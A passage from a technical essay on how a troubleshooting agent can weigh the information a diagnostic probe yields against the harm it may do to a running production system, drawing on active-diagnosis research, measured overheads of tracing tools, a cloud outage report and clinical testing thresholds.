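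Work at IBM applied the same idea to computer networks, where the probes resemble those of a troubleshooting agent. *Adaptive diagnosis in distributed systems* (Rish, Brodie and colleagues, 2005) defines a probe as an end-to-end test transaction that collects information about a system's performance. *Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation* (2012) gives pings, email messages and web page requests as examples. Without noise, a probe fails exactly when at least one machine on its path has failed.

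Scoring probes this way lets an agent choose ones that test many machines at once. Suppose one of eight machines has failed and each is equally likely to be at fault. A probe that passes through four of them removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and three well-chosen probes always find the fault. Testing the machines one at a time takes 4.4 probes on average and at most seven.

Probes can be sent as a fixed set on a schedule or chosen during the incident. *Active Probing*, by Brodie, Rish and colleagues, describes the fixed schedule as needing a large number of artificial transactions. Their method instead computes the most informative next probe, sends it, updates the probabilities and repeats. *Active Probing Strategies for Problem Diagnosis in Distributed Systems* (Brodie, Rish and colleagues, 2003) reports that this significantly reduced the number of probes. In a production network, fewer probes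 also mean less extra traffic.

### Scoring probes from an incomplete list

An agent usually scores its probes against a short list of causes, and the scores can change if a cause is missing from the list. Rodler's *Random vs. Best-First* (2022) gives an example with four possible diagnoses. With all four on the list, one measurement splits the probability 55 to 45 and another splits it 72 to 28, so the first is better. If the most probable diagnosis is missing, the first appears to split the probability 28 to 72 and the second 55 to 45, so the agent would choose the second, even though it is worse.

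Rodler then tested how much this matters in practice, using eight faulty knowledge bases, which are collections of logical statements that contradict one another or imply something false. The experiment varied how the program chose its list of diagnoses, how many it listed (from 2 to 50) and which of four rules it used to score measurements. For each combination, the program had to find ten randomly chosen target diagnoses.

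Rodler found that when information gain was the scoring rule, listing the most probable diagnoses first led to the fewest measurements, although statistical practice would suggest using a random sample of the possible diagnoses. A few leading diagnoses often held most of the probability, which made them a good basis for predicting measurement results. A longer list did not reliably reduce the number of measurements. But with a riskier scoring rule, which favors measurements that might eliminate all but one diagnosis at once, the most-probable-first list needed 58 measurements on one knowledge base, compared with 25 for a random list.

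This is encouraging for a troubleshooting agent, which will also tend to list the most likely causes first. But the target in these tests was always one of the minimal diagnoses, and the program drew its lists from those same diagnoses. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the simplest explanations did not include the true one. They planted three faults in each of ten programs and simulated the test results. When the method considered only minimal diagnoses, it wasted 17% to 318% more effort than running the tests in random order. When it also considered minimal diagnoses with one more faulty component added, it wasted 34% to 79% less effort than random order.

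The "something else" entry in an agent's table has a similar purpose. Without it, a probe scores 0 whenever every listed cause predicts the same result, even if it is the only probe that could reveal an unlisted cause.

### Noisy results

The shortcut that equates the gain with the entropy of the result works only for reliable probes. Otherwise, some of the uncertainty in the result is noise, and the agent has to subtract it:

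gain = entropy of the result − average entropy of the result once the cause is known

In the earlier case, the lock table query detects contention only 80% of the time when contention is the cause. If it never reports contention otherwise, it will report contention with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the entropy of the result is 0.795 bits. Once the cause is known, the result's entropy is 0.722 bits if the cause is contention and zero if it is anything else. The gain is therefore 0.795 − 0.3 × 0.722 = 0.578 bits, compared with 0.881 bits for a reliable query, and the lock table falls from third place to last, behind the heap dump.

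If the first query finds nothing, a second is expected to remove another 0.28 bits of uncertainty, if its errors are independent of the first query's. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the contention comes and goes. But if the first query missed the lock because it reads the wrong database, every repetition will miss it too and remove no uncertainty.

*Multi-path Probabilistic Available Bandwidth Estimation through Bayesian Active Learning* (2010) describes a method for estimating the spare capacity of a network path from noisy measurements. Each probe sends data at a chosen rate to test whether that rate is above or below the available capacity. Earlier methods kept an upper and a lower bound and searched between them, so a single wrong result could exclude the true value. The 2010 method keeps a probability for every possible value, so a wrong result shifts the probabilities without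 excluding any value. It sends the next probe at the median, where the true capacity is equally likely to be higher or lower.

An agent can allow for a probe's noise only if it knows how noisy the probe is. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues studied this with bugs that cause failures only on some inputs. For each component, their method needs an estimate of how often a test that runs it would miss a bug in it. When they simulated test results that matched these estimates exactly, choosing tests by information gain reduced wasted effort on all ten programs, by 20% to 82% compared with random order. With real test results and a single fault, it reduced wasted effort on six programs by 15% to 80%, made little difference on two, and increased it on the other two, by 179% on tot_info and 279% on tcas.

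The paper attributes these two failures mainly to poor estimates of how often bugs go unnoticed, and concludes that such errors do much more harm when choosing the next test than when updating probabilities afterwards. Running tests in random order still led to a good diagnosis on the same two programs. In production, few teams know how often a given query misses the fault it is meant to detect, so an agent should give little weight to small differences between scores. The paper's remedy was to use information gain to choose the first few tests, where it helps most, and then switch to random order.

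### Gain per unit of cost

Probes also differ in how long they take. The simplest adjustment is to divide each probe's expected gain by the time it takes and choose the probe with the highest ratio. Golovin and Krause extend their guarantees to this rule, as long as the objective has the diminishing-returns property. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues use the same rule, dividing a test's information gain by its running time.

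In the checkout example, suppose that reading the configuration history and querying the lock table each take 1 minute, a heap dump takes 4, and the restart takes 15 because the agent has to watch for a relapse. With reliable results, the four probes score 0.97, 0.88, 0.18 and 0.08 bits per minute, respectively. The restart drops from first to last only because it is slow. If the agent could read the result after a minute, the restart would rank first again, even though it would be just as dangerous to customers.

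Rodler and colleagues handle cost differently. Their method first finds the best way to split the candidates, then finds the lowest-cost query that produces this split. It can also favor measurements that built-in sensors can make automatically, which for a troubleshooting agent would mean using existing telemetry before running a new command. They tested it on eight faulty knowledge bases with 49 to 33,203 components, using lists of 10 to 80 candidate diagnoses. The two steps always took less than 0.03 seconds, but the tests did not measure how much cost the method saves over a whole diagnosis.

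This method uses cost only to choose between queries that are equally or almost equally informative. In the checkout example, no other probe comes close to the restart's 1.157 bits, so the method would choose the restart however high its cost.

Both approaches depend on what the designer counts against a probe. Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017), in *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach*, list time, manpower and equipment. The IBM researchers counted test transactions, and Siddiqi and Huang counted measurements. These are reasonable choices for a circuit on a bench or a test suite on a spare machine, where a badly chosen probe at worst wastes effort. None of them includes damage to the system under diagnosis, so a query that returns in one second but blocks every payment for the next ten minutes scores the same as a harmless one-second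 query.

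## How a diagnostic command can disturb a running system

A diagnostic probe can add load, block other work, write data unexpectedly, destroy evidence or expose private information, and one command may do several of these. Software manuals include warnings about many specific commands, and engineers have measured the effects of some of them.

### Added load

Every probe uses processor time, memory or disk capacity that the service might need. System-call tracing is one of the better-measured examples. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or send data over a network. A trace of these calls can show which file or connection a stuck program is waiting for. Strace, a common Linux tool for tracing them, pauses the program twice for each call, when the call begins and when it ends (Gregg, 2014, *strace wow much syscall*).

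Gregg measured how much strace slows a program in a worst case, one that copies one byte at a time and so makes system calls as fast as it can. The program took 0.10 seconds alone and 46 seconds under strace, or 442 times as long. It slowed this much even though Gregg had set strace to report only a type of call that the program never made. The tool's manual, *strace(1)*, describes a faster mode that stops the program only for the calls under study. That mode doesn't work on a process that is already running, which is usually what an agent needs to examine in production.

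Newer tracing tools, such as bpftrace, record events inside the operating system without pausing the program for each one. In *bpftrace vs. strace*, milek (2023) tested both tools on a program that made four million system calls. The program took just under 1 second untraced, about 1.2 seconds with bpftrace and 49 seconds with strace. Most services do other work between system calls, so they would slow down less than these test programs.

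The newer tools can still slow a system significantly if they record too much. Piotrowski, in *Benchmarking Performance Overhead of DTrace on FreeBSD and eBPF on Linux*, timed a more realistic job, compiling an operating system kernel. The tracing tool DTrace slowed the job by 8% when it traced all system calls, the file-system functions and every kernel function whose name began with "a". When Piotrowski added the functions beginning with "b" and "v", the slowdown rose to 386%. An agent can cause a similar slowdown with one overly broad pattern.

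Database queries carry a similar risk. If the agent searches the shop's payment records by a field that has no index, the database has to read every record, using the same disks and memory it needs for new payments.

Listing everything in a Kubernetes cluster is a natural first step for an agent, but it can overload the API server, the program through which people and software read and change the state of the cluster. *Enhancing Kubernetes API Server Efficiency with API Streaming* (Kubernetes, 2024) explains that the server used to build the whole response in memory before it sent the first byte. In the project's test, 16 clients each requested the same 400 objects of 1 MB, and the server ran out of memory and crashed. Clusters often have spare API servers, but the post warns that the requests would probably move to the next server and overload it too.

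Later versions are much more robust. In a Kubernetes (2025) test of ten simultaneous requests for 1 GB each, version 1.33 used 3 GB of memory, compared with 70 to 80 GB before. According to the 1.37 release notes (Kubernetes, 2026), since version 1.36 the server has also rejected some resource-intensive requests while it refills its cache. A separate post (Kubernetes, 2026) describes a change in 1.37 that reduces the memory needed to read large collections from etcd, the cluster's database. The risk of a listing command therefore depends on the cluster's version as well as its size, and an agent can check both using few resources.

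Kubernetes also limits how many requests the API server handles at once. According to Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, the server estimates how many objects a list request will return and counts a large request as several ordinary ones. But the limits don't cover two common diagnostic steps, following a log and running a command inside a container. They also exempt the most privileged group of administrators, so an agent with full administrator credentials can freely send requests that put a heavy load on the server.

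A restart can cause the same kind of load indirectly. The consultancy Palark describes an ordinary restart of an API server in a customer's production cluster. Copies of one application responded by requesting full lists of objects to refill their caches. As a result, etcd's memory use nearly tripled, and all the master nodes, the machines that manage the cluster, restarted one after another.

### The OpenAI outage of December 2024

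On December 11, 2024, a new telemetry service took down ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products. OpenAI's outage report, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, says the service was meant to collect detailed metrics from the Kubernetes control plane, which manages a cluster and includes the API server. The service's configuration caused every node in each cluster to send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request used more resources in larger clusters.

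Large clusters therefore had more nodes sending requests, and each request took more work to process. If the work per request rises in proportion to cluster size, a cluster with ten times as many nodes receives a hundred times the load. This helps explain why OpenAI saw no problem when it tried the change on a test cluster the day before.

Caching also hid the problem for a while during the rollout. Services in the clusters find one another by name through the Domain Name System (DNS), which depended on the control plane. Each node cached recent answers, so services kept working for up to 20 minutes after the control plane began having problems. By the time failures became visible, the change had reached most clusters. Once the cached answers had expired, a surge of new lookups added to the load.

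Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, the minute customers first noticed a problem. They needed the API servers to remove the telemetry service, but those servers were too overloaded to respond. The engineers shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the API servers and gave those servers more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the engineers had identified the cause.

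Before the rollout, OpenAI checked how much processor time and memory the telemetry service would use, but not how much work it would create for the API servers. A troubleshooting agent can easily repeat this error, because the command it runs may use almost no processor time or memory on its own machine. One agent is unlikely to create as much load as thousands of nodes sending requests together, but an agent that runs a command on every node in a loop comes closer, as do several agents responding to the same alert.

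### Blocking

Some probes use few resources but make other work wait. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, normally runs commands one at a time, so one slow command delays all the others. Its KEYS command lists every entry whose name matches a pattern. According to the Redis documentation, an entry-level laptop can scan a million entries in 40 milliseconds, but the command "may ruin performance" on a large database. At that speed, scanning 100 million entries would take 4 seconds, and any payment that needed the database during the scan would have to wait.

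The documentation describes KEYS as a debugging command, which could lead an agent to choose it. Valkey, a database derived from Redis, places KEYS in both its "read" and "dangerous" categories, so a rule that allowed every "read" command would allow it. The *KEYS* page from Upstash, a hosting company, says the command returns an error on databases with more than 100,000 entries. It recommends SCAN, which goes through the entries in small batches and lets other commands run in between.

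A heap dump pauses only one process, but the pause can be long, because a Java program typically stops all its threads while it writes its memory to disk. If the checkout instance has 16 GB in use and the disk can write 500 MB per second, the pause lasts about 32 seconds. Kubernetes may treat the instance as dead during the pause and restart it, which destroys the process the agent was examining. The dump file can also fill the disk.

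Attaching the debugger gdb to a running process halts it until the engineer lets it continue. If an agent halts the checkout process and then spends half a minute deciding which variable to read, the process stays frozen for that time. Tracing tools can also halt a program by accident. Gregg cites past bugs in strace that left programs stopped after tracing, which in production could cause an outage until someone noticed and resumed them. According to the strace manual, attaching to a process can also, on some platforms, make a system call fail with a spurious error. A program that doesn't retry the call may then behave unpredictably.

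### Hidden writes

Other probes look like reads but change data. In PostgreSQL, EXPLAIN shows the steps the database would take to carry out a statement, without running it. EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement and reports how long each step took. This is useful for a slow search, but if the statement is a deletion, the database deletes the rows. Suppose the agent finds a slow statement in the checkout log that deducts a payment from a customer's store credit. Running EXPLAIN ANALYZE on that statement to find out why it is slow would deduct the payment again. Running the command inside a transaction and then rolling back undoes the deduction, but the statement still holds its locks until the rollback, and lock contention may be the fault the agent is investigating.

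Web requests can also have side effects that an agent doesn't expect. The HTTP standard defines GET requests as safe, meaning that the sender is asking only for information, but nothing forces developers to follow this convention. An internal page may empty a cache or start a job whenever anyone opens it, even if an agent is only checking whether the page responds.

Resetting statistics is a less obvious way to disturb a database. Databases keep running totals of the rows they have read and changed, and an investigator may reset these to get a clean starting point. The reset erases history that another investigator might need, though it doesn't affect customer data. In PostgreSQL, the automatic cleanup process uses some of the same totals to decide when a table needs maintenance, so a reset can delay that maintenance. This can slow the database days later, when few people would connect the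 slowdown with the reset.

### Lost evidence and exposed data

A restart clears a process's memory and drops its open connections and the requests it was handling. Telemetry already sent to another machine survives, but logs that exist only inside the container may disappear when Kubernetes replaces it. Google notes that responders who restore service first can still preserve evidence such as logs.

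Smaller probes can also destroy evidence. Detailed logging can fill a size-limited log and push out the entries from when the fault began. By default, Java's standard heap dump command first discards objects that the program can no longer reach. This does little harm when the agent is looking for a leak, since leaked objects remain, but more when the agent needs to find out what the program was creating and discarding so quickly.

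Heap dumps and traces can also expose private data. A dump of the checkout process may contain customers' card numbers and the database password. The strace manual describes an option that prints all the data a program reads from chosen files or network connections. When a troubleshooting agent collects that output, it enters the language model's input and may then go to an outside company that runs the model or remain in a stored transcript. Deleting the original file later does not remove these copies, and no alert reports the exposure because the service keeps running normally.

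### The probe effect

A probe that disturbs the system can also give a misleading answer, because the result partly reflects the system's response to being measured. Engineers call this the probe effect. Piotrowski calls it "inevitable" with powerful tracing tools, and Gregg warns that strace can distort timings so badly that it is a poor choice for investigating delays. If an agent traces a slow checkout process, it will see slow system calls whether or not they caused the original slowness.

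Active tests can also distort later results. According to Google's troubleshooting chapter, giving a process more processors may make data races more likely. Data races are errors that depend on the order in which parallel operations finish, and an agent that sees them after such a change could blame them on the original fault. The chapter advises investigators to make changes systematically and keep notes so that they can return the system to its earlier state.

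In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which every probe changed the next result. Their method checks whether a software tool that an agent is about to use is genuine by sending it a set of requests and comparing the responses with a trusted record. They tested it on a counter that adds to a running total on each call and returns the new total. The genuine counter added 1 per call and an impostor added 2.

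Each of the 30 trials used eight probes. When the probes shared one continuous session, earlier calls had already raised the total, so the genuine counter no longer matched its own record, and the method made no selection in any of the 30 trials. When each set of probes ran on a fresh copy of the server, the method identified the genuine counter in all 30.

Chen and colleagues designed the counter to change on every call, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tools are. Their method could also return no answer. An agent that expects one of a few listed results can't do this, so a heap dump taken after a restart can lead it to the wrong cause. The agent can reduce this risk by leaving one instance of the service untouched for comparison and by taking the same lightweight reading, such as the error rate, before and after each probe.

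### How the state of the system changes the risk

A command that has been safe in the past may not be safe in the system's current state. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) gives the example of rolling a program back to an earlier version, which is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration.

Load matters even more often. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time. The average response time is then

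response time = service time / (1 − utilization)

Service time is how long a request takes when there is no queue, and utilization is the fraction of the server's capacity in use. Suppose a probe uses an extra 10% of that capacity. The table gives the average response time as a multiple of the service time.

| Utilization before the probe | Response time before | Response time during the probe |
|---|---|---|
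| 40% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 |
| 95% | 20 | Grows for as long as the probe runs |

With the server at 40% of capacity, customers would hardly notice the probe. At 95%, the probe gives the server more work than it can do, and the queue keeps growing. Real services have many servers and less regular traffic, so the exact figures differ, but response times still climb steeply near full capacity.

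A probe's effects can continue after it finishes if customers' software retries failed requests. Suppose checkout can handle 1,000 requests per second and is receiving 950 when the agent starts a one-minute query that takes up 10% of its capacity. Checkout can now handle only 900 requests per second, so the queue grows by 50 every second. After 36 seconds, 1,800 requests are queued and a new request has to wait two seconds. If customers' software gives up after two seconds and tries once more, the service soon receives up to 1,900 requests per second and spends its time on requests that nobody is waiting for. It stays overloaded even after the query ends and capacity returns to 1,000. Without the retries, the queue would have cleared about a minute after the query finished. If checkout had been receiving only 400 requests per second, no lasting queue would have formed.

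This is a serious problem for a troubleshooting agent because many incidents involve saturation. Lock contention, a memory leak and a faulty node all reduce the checkout service's capacity, while failed payments cause retries that increase demand. The restart in the running example also becomes dangerous when the service is near capacity. If checkout has ten instances at 40% utilization, stopping one raises the other nine to 44%. If the ten are at 95%, the remaining nine would need to run at 106%.

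Tests at normal load are therefore a poor guide to what a probe will do during an incident. TechTarget's *Monitoring distributed systems means first, do no harm* reports a conference speaker's advice that engineers learn how their tools affect a heavily loaded system before a crisis. Similarly, Google calls an outage "a terrible opportunity" to try a risky recovery procedure for the first time. During the incident, an agent can at least check utilization before it runs anything resource-intensive, since the telemetry usually already includes that reading.

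### What the agent has to estimate

To compare the risks of different probes, the agent needs to estimate five things about each one: how likely it is to cause harm, how much of the system and how many users it could harm (which engineers often call the blast radius), how long the harm would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and what evidence the probe would destroy. The table gives these estimates for the two riskier probes in the checkout example.

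| Quantity | Heap dump of one instance | Restart of one instance on another node |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | Nearly certain, because the process always pauses | 5% chance of an outage |
| Size | Customers whose payments are on that instance | Possibly all customers, if the other instances become overloaded |
| Duration | About 32 seconds for 16 GB of memory | 40 minutes |
| Reversibility | The pause ends by itself, but leaked card numbers cannot be recalled | Bringing the instance back may not clear a backlog of retries |
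| Evidence lost | Objects that the program had stopped using | Everything in the memory of the process |

A single risk score would hide the difference between these two probes. The heap dump almost always causes a small, short disruption, while the restart usually causes little trouble but occasionally a great deal. A probe may also cause several kinds of harm with different probabilities, and the agent should estimate each separately. The heap dump, for example, causes a pause and could also leak card numbers.

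The agent can fairly easily estimate the length of a pause from the amount of memory and the speed of the disk, and it can often look up what a command blocks or changes in a manual. The chance of a rare outage is much harder to estimate. If a restart has a 5% chance of causing one, ten restarts in a row will still go smoothly 60% of the time. A team needs 59 restarts without an outage to reject a 5% risk with 95% confidence, and those restarts should have happened under a load similar to the current one. Few teams have restarted a service that often when it was close to saturation.

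Even a long record of a tool's behavior can go out of date. Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 published tools over eleven weeks, and 7 began to respond differently although their recorded versions had not changed. The researchers measured responses rather than side effects, but an update that changes a tool's responses can also change its side effects.

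## Weighing information against the risk of harm

An agent can estimate how many bits of uncertainty each diagnostic probe should remove and how many minutes of outage it may cause. In the checkout example, the restart is expected to remove 1.157 bits, more than any other probe. It also has a 5% chance of causing a 40-minute outage, which gives an expected 2 minutes of outage per restart (0.05 × 40). Researchers in machine learning, medicine and control engineering have proposed several rules for combining such estimates, and the rules lead to different decisions about the restart.

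### Subtracting a penalty for risk

The simplest rule converts bits into minutes at a fixed price, v, and subtracts the expected harm:

score = v × gain − expected harm

The score depends on how many minutes of outage the shop would accept to remove one bit of uncertainty. Reading the configuration history gains 0.971 bits and does almost no harm. The restart gains 0.186 bits more but adds 2 minutes of outage, so it scores higher only if the shop would accept more than 2 / 0.186 = 10.8 minutes per bit.

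This break-even point changes during the investigation. If the configuration history shows no problem, restarting an instance would gain 1.459 bits and querying the lock table 1 bit. The restart is then better if the agent would accept more than 4.4 minutes of outage per bit, and the lock table is better if it would accept less. If the lock table is also clean, the restart and the heap dump would each remove the last 0.918 bits, so the choice depends only on their harms. The heap dump is better unless the shop considers its pause and the possible exposure of card numbers worse than the restart's 2 minutes of outage.

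The rule's weakness is that nobody knows how much expected harm one bit of information is worth. An engineer can say what a ten-minute outage cost the shop, but has no similar experience of valuing a bit.

### Limiting the chance of harm

Safe active learning, a branch of machine learning, avoids setting a price. The learner considers only experiments that are probably safe and chooses the most informative of them. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) states this as a constrained optimization:

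maximize gain, subject to P(harm) ≤ α

The learner usually estimates the probability of harm with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untried setting and gives a margin of error. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) lets the user set the safety level and require more certainty when a violation would critically damage the system than when it would only cause a delay.

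With a 1% limit on the chance of an outage, the checkout agent cannot restart anything. It reads the configuration history, queries the lock table, and then takes a heap dump, stopping when it finds the cause. With a 6% limit, it restarts an instance first, because the restart has the highest information gain of the permitted probes. A small change in the limit thus moves the restart from forbidden to first choice, because the rule ignores any risk below the limit.

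The result also depends on what counts as harm. A heap dump almost always pauses a process, so a limit on any interruption to customers would exclude it too. The agent would then have no way to tell a memory leak from a faulty node.

Another problem is that the limit usually applies to each experiment separately. The experiments in *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) required a 97.7% probability of safety for each point. The agents in the SREGym tests ran up to about 28 read-only commands before their first attempted fix. If 28 probes each had exactly a 97.7% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful probe would be 48%. An agent therefore also needs a limit on the total risk of an investigation.

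*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* applies the safety limit to the whole path a system takes from one setting to another, even though the learner measures only at the end. The path matters for a restart too, because the service has to keep working with one instance fewer until the restart finishes.

The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) starts from one setting that the user knows is safe. It treats another setting as safe only if the pessimistic end of its predicted range meets the safety requirement. It then chooses the experiments that will reveal the most about whether the remaining settings are safe.

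A troubleshooting agent can investigate risk in the same way. Suppose the restart's 5% risk of an outage is an average of two situations. In one incident out of five, the service is close to saturation and the risk is 25%. In the other four incidents, a restart is harmless. If saturation is equally likely under all four causes, checking utilization gives the agent 0 bits of information about the cause, but it shows whether the restart is safe.

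Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander, in *A sequential test selection algorithm for fault isolation*, reverse the constraint. They require the tests to tell faults apart to a set degree, and minimize a quantity such as computing time. A designer could minimize expected harm instead. The checkout agent would then choose the three read-only probes, which together separate all four causes. If it couldn't take heap dumps, it would have to include the restart, however dangerous, because no other remaining probe can tell a leak from a faulty node.

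### Why bits are the wrong currency

All of these rules reward an agent for distinguishing between causes, even when the distinction doesn't affect the repair. Suppose the quickest repair for both a memory leak and a faulty node is to restart every instance on other machines. The agent then has three possible repairs, whose probabilities of being the right one are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

The configuration history still provides 0.971 bits of information about which repair to make. The restart now provides only 0.881 bits, the same as the lock table, because distinguishing a leak from a faulty node no longer counts. If the configuration history and the lock table are both clean, the agent already knows the right repair. Checking them in that order takes 1.6 probes on average, the same as for the best plan in the earlier calculation, and never uses a restart as a test.

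Without this grouping, the agent would still have 0.918 bits of uncertainty after the two clean results and would keep probing while customers could not pay. The developers will eventually need to know whether there is a leak, because a leak will return. If the pause is acceptable, the agent can save a heap dump for them before the repair, but it doesn't need to analyze it first.

Measuring information in bits also leaves out the stakes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Value of Information* about language models that must decide whether to ask a user another question. In one test, a guessing game, a correct answer was worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. An agent can be equally uncertain in both cases, but it should be willing to ask more questions about the diagnosis.

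### Value of information

The value of information from a probe is how much running it is expected to improve the agent's final decision. To calculate it, the agent estimates the average outcome of the best action it could take after seeing the probe's result, then subtracts the estimated outcome of the best action it could take now. Dong and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each question, and their agent acts as soon as no question is worth its penalty. In their tests, this rule matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. They used a fixed penalty per question, but in production the penalty depends on the probe and the state of the system.

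For troubleshooting, the outcome is the cost of getting the system working again. Heckerman and colleagues first calculate this cost without any further observations. If exactly one component is faulty, and the cost of each repair doesn't depend on the others, the best order is to start with the repair that has the highest ratio of probability to cost. The expected cost of repair is then

ECR = C₁ + (1 − p₁) × C₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂) × C₃ + …

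The expected cost of a sequence of repairs is the sum of each repair's cost multiplied by the chance that the earlier repairs failed. The expected cost of making an observation first is the cost of the observation plus the average of this sum, recalculated for each possible result.

Suppose each of the four causes in the checkout example has its own repair, which takes 10 minutes including a check of whether it worked. A wrong repair does no other harm. If the agent tries the repairs in order of likelihood, the expected time is 10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 20 minutes. If it reads the configuration history first, the expected repair time falls to 14 minutes, so the probe saves 6 minutes of repair time and takes 1 minute to run. The table gives the same calculation for all four probes, using the running times from the earlier example and counting a minute of delay as a minute of outage. Assuming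 that checkout has ten instances, a 32-second pause in one of them counts as about 0.05 minutes of full outage.

| First probe | Gain (bits) | Repair time saved (minutes) | Time to run (minutes) | Expected outage (minutes) | Net value (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration history | 0.97 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Query the lock table | 0.88 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Take a heap dump | 0.72 | 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
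| Restart one instance on another node | 1.16 | 7 | 15 | 2 | −10 |

The restart saves the most repair time, but its drawbacks far outweigh that saving. Even if the agent could read the result after one minute, the net value would be only 4. The configuration history and the lock table have different gains but equal value, because the agent would try the configuration repair first even without confirming that cause.

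The agent can also use this calculation to decide when to stop probing. If the configuration history and the lock table are both clean, the cause is a leak with probability 0.67 or a faulty node with probability 0.33. Trying the two repairs in that order takes 13.3 minutes on average, and knowing the cause would reduce this to 10. A heap dump would save 3.3 minutes of repair time but take 4 minutes to run, so the agent should start repairing, even though the dump would identify the cause with certainty.

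Breese and Heckerman used the method to compare a repair, a passive observation and an active test for the computer that could not print over a network. The expected time to fix the problem was 13.62 minutes if repairs started immediately. Checking the printer's location before starting repairs raised this to 13.71 minutes, so the observation was not worth making. Trying a local printer reduced it to 12.98 minutes, including 2 minutes to change the setting and restore it. In simulations, a troubleshooter that could suggest such tests took 13.4 minutes on average to fix a problem, compared with 14.4 for one that could not.

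The active test was the best option because it could do almost no harm. Its advantage over immediate repair was only 0.64 minutes, so a 5% chance of a side effect lasting more than 13 minutes would have erased that advantage.

Heckerman and colleagues' method also includes a "service call", which hands the problem to someone who can certainly fix it. For an agent, this could mean waking an engineer. In the checkout example, reading the configuration history, then the lock table if necessary, and then starting repairs takes 12.6 minutes on average. The agent should hand over the incident immediately only if the engineer would restore service faster than that.

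### The testing thresholds

Doctors have long faced the same choice, because a biopsy or an invasive scan can injure the patient. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has the disease. The test is worth its risk only when the probability falls between them. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, called the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one, called the test-treatment threshold.

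The same derivation works for a suspected fault. Suppose the agent suspects one cause with probability p. The repair saves 60 minutes of outage if the suspicion is right and costs 20 minutes if it is wrong. Without a probe, the expected benefit of the repair is

60p − 20(1 − p) = 80p − 20

This is positive when p is above 25%, so the agent should make the repair in that case and otherwise leave the system alone.

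Now suppose that a probe detects the fault 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. Running the probe costs c minutes, including both its running time and its expected harm. If the agent makes the repair only after a positive result, the expected benefit is

0.9 × 60p − 0.1 × 20(1 − p) − c = 56p − 2 − c

The probe is better than doing nothing when 56p − 2 − c is above zero, which means p is above the testing threshold of (2 + c) / 56. It is better than an immediate repair when 56p − 2 − c is greater than 80p − 20, which means p is below the test-treatment threshold of (18 − c) / 24.

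| Cost of the probe (minutes) | Probe only if the probability is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% and 75% |
| 2 | 7% and 67% |
| 6 | 14% and 50% |
| 10 | 21% and 33% |
| 12 | Never |

A probe is most valuable when the agent is undecided about the repair, which here happens at a probability of 25%. At that point the probe saves an expected 56 × 0.25 − 2 = 12 minutes, before subtracting the delay and expected outage it adds. A probe that adds 12 minutes or more is therefore never worth running. This rules out the restart, which adds 17 minutes (15 of watching and 2 expected minutes of outage). Entropy would instead put the peak at 50%, where uncertainty about a single yes-or-no question is greatest.

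Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the general form of these thresholds and confirm that the range between them shrinks as a test becomes more harmful or more expensive. Some versions of the calculation use only the test's accuracy, and de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) warn in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that a harmful or expensive test may then not be worth running even between the thresholds. In the example above, leaving out the probe's 2-minute penalty would lead the agent to run it at probabilities of 5% and 70%, where it does more harm than good.

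De Rooij and colleagues also found that doctors typically said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis at a probability between 20% and 50%, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. One explanation is that people feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

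Engineers may have a similar bias, since it is easier to blame someone for an outage that a probe caused than for one that lasted longer because nobody ran the probe. A company may have good reasons to give extra weight to harm that its own agent causes. If so, it should state that weight explicitly and include it in the estimate of the probe's harm, so that others can question it.

### Planning the order of probes

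The calculations so far cover only the next probe. Planning a whole sequence of probes can show that the agent should leave a dangerous probe until later, when safer ones may have made it unnecessary. The table compares four plans for the checkout example, each of which stops as soon as the agent knows the cause.

| Order of probes | Average number of probes | Expected outage (minutes) | Average time (minutes) |
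|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, configuration history | 1.7 | 2.0 | 15.7 |
| Configuration history, restart | 1.6 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Configuration history, lock table, restart | 1.9 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Configuration history, lock table, heap dump | 1.9 | 0.02 | 2.8 |

Reading the configuration history and then restarting uses the fewest probes, but 60% of incidents still reach the restart, for an average outage of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes. Reading the lock table in between reduces that share to 30% and the average outage to 0.6 minutes, but takes 0.3 more probes on average. If all probes took the same time, the longer order would be better whenever each probe took under 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 minutes.

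With the more realistic times in the last column, checking the lock table takes 1 minute and the restart takes 15, so the longer order is both safer and faster. The heap dump is an even better last step if the shop can protect the card numbers in it.

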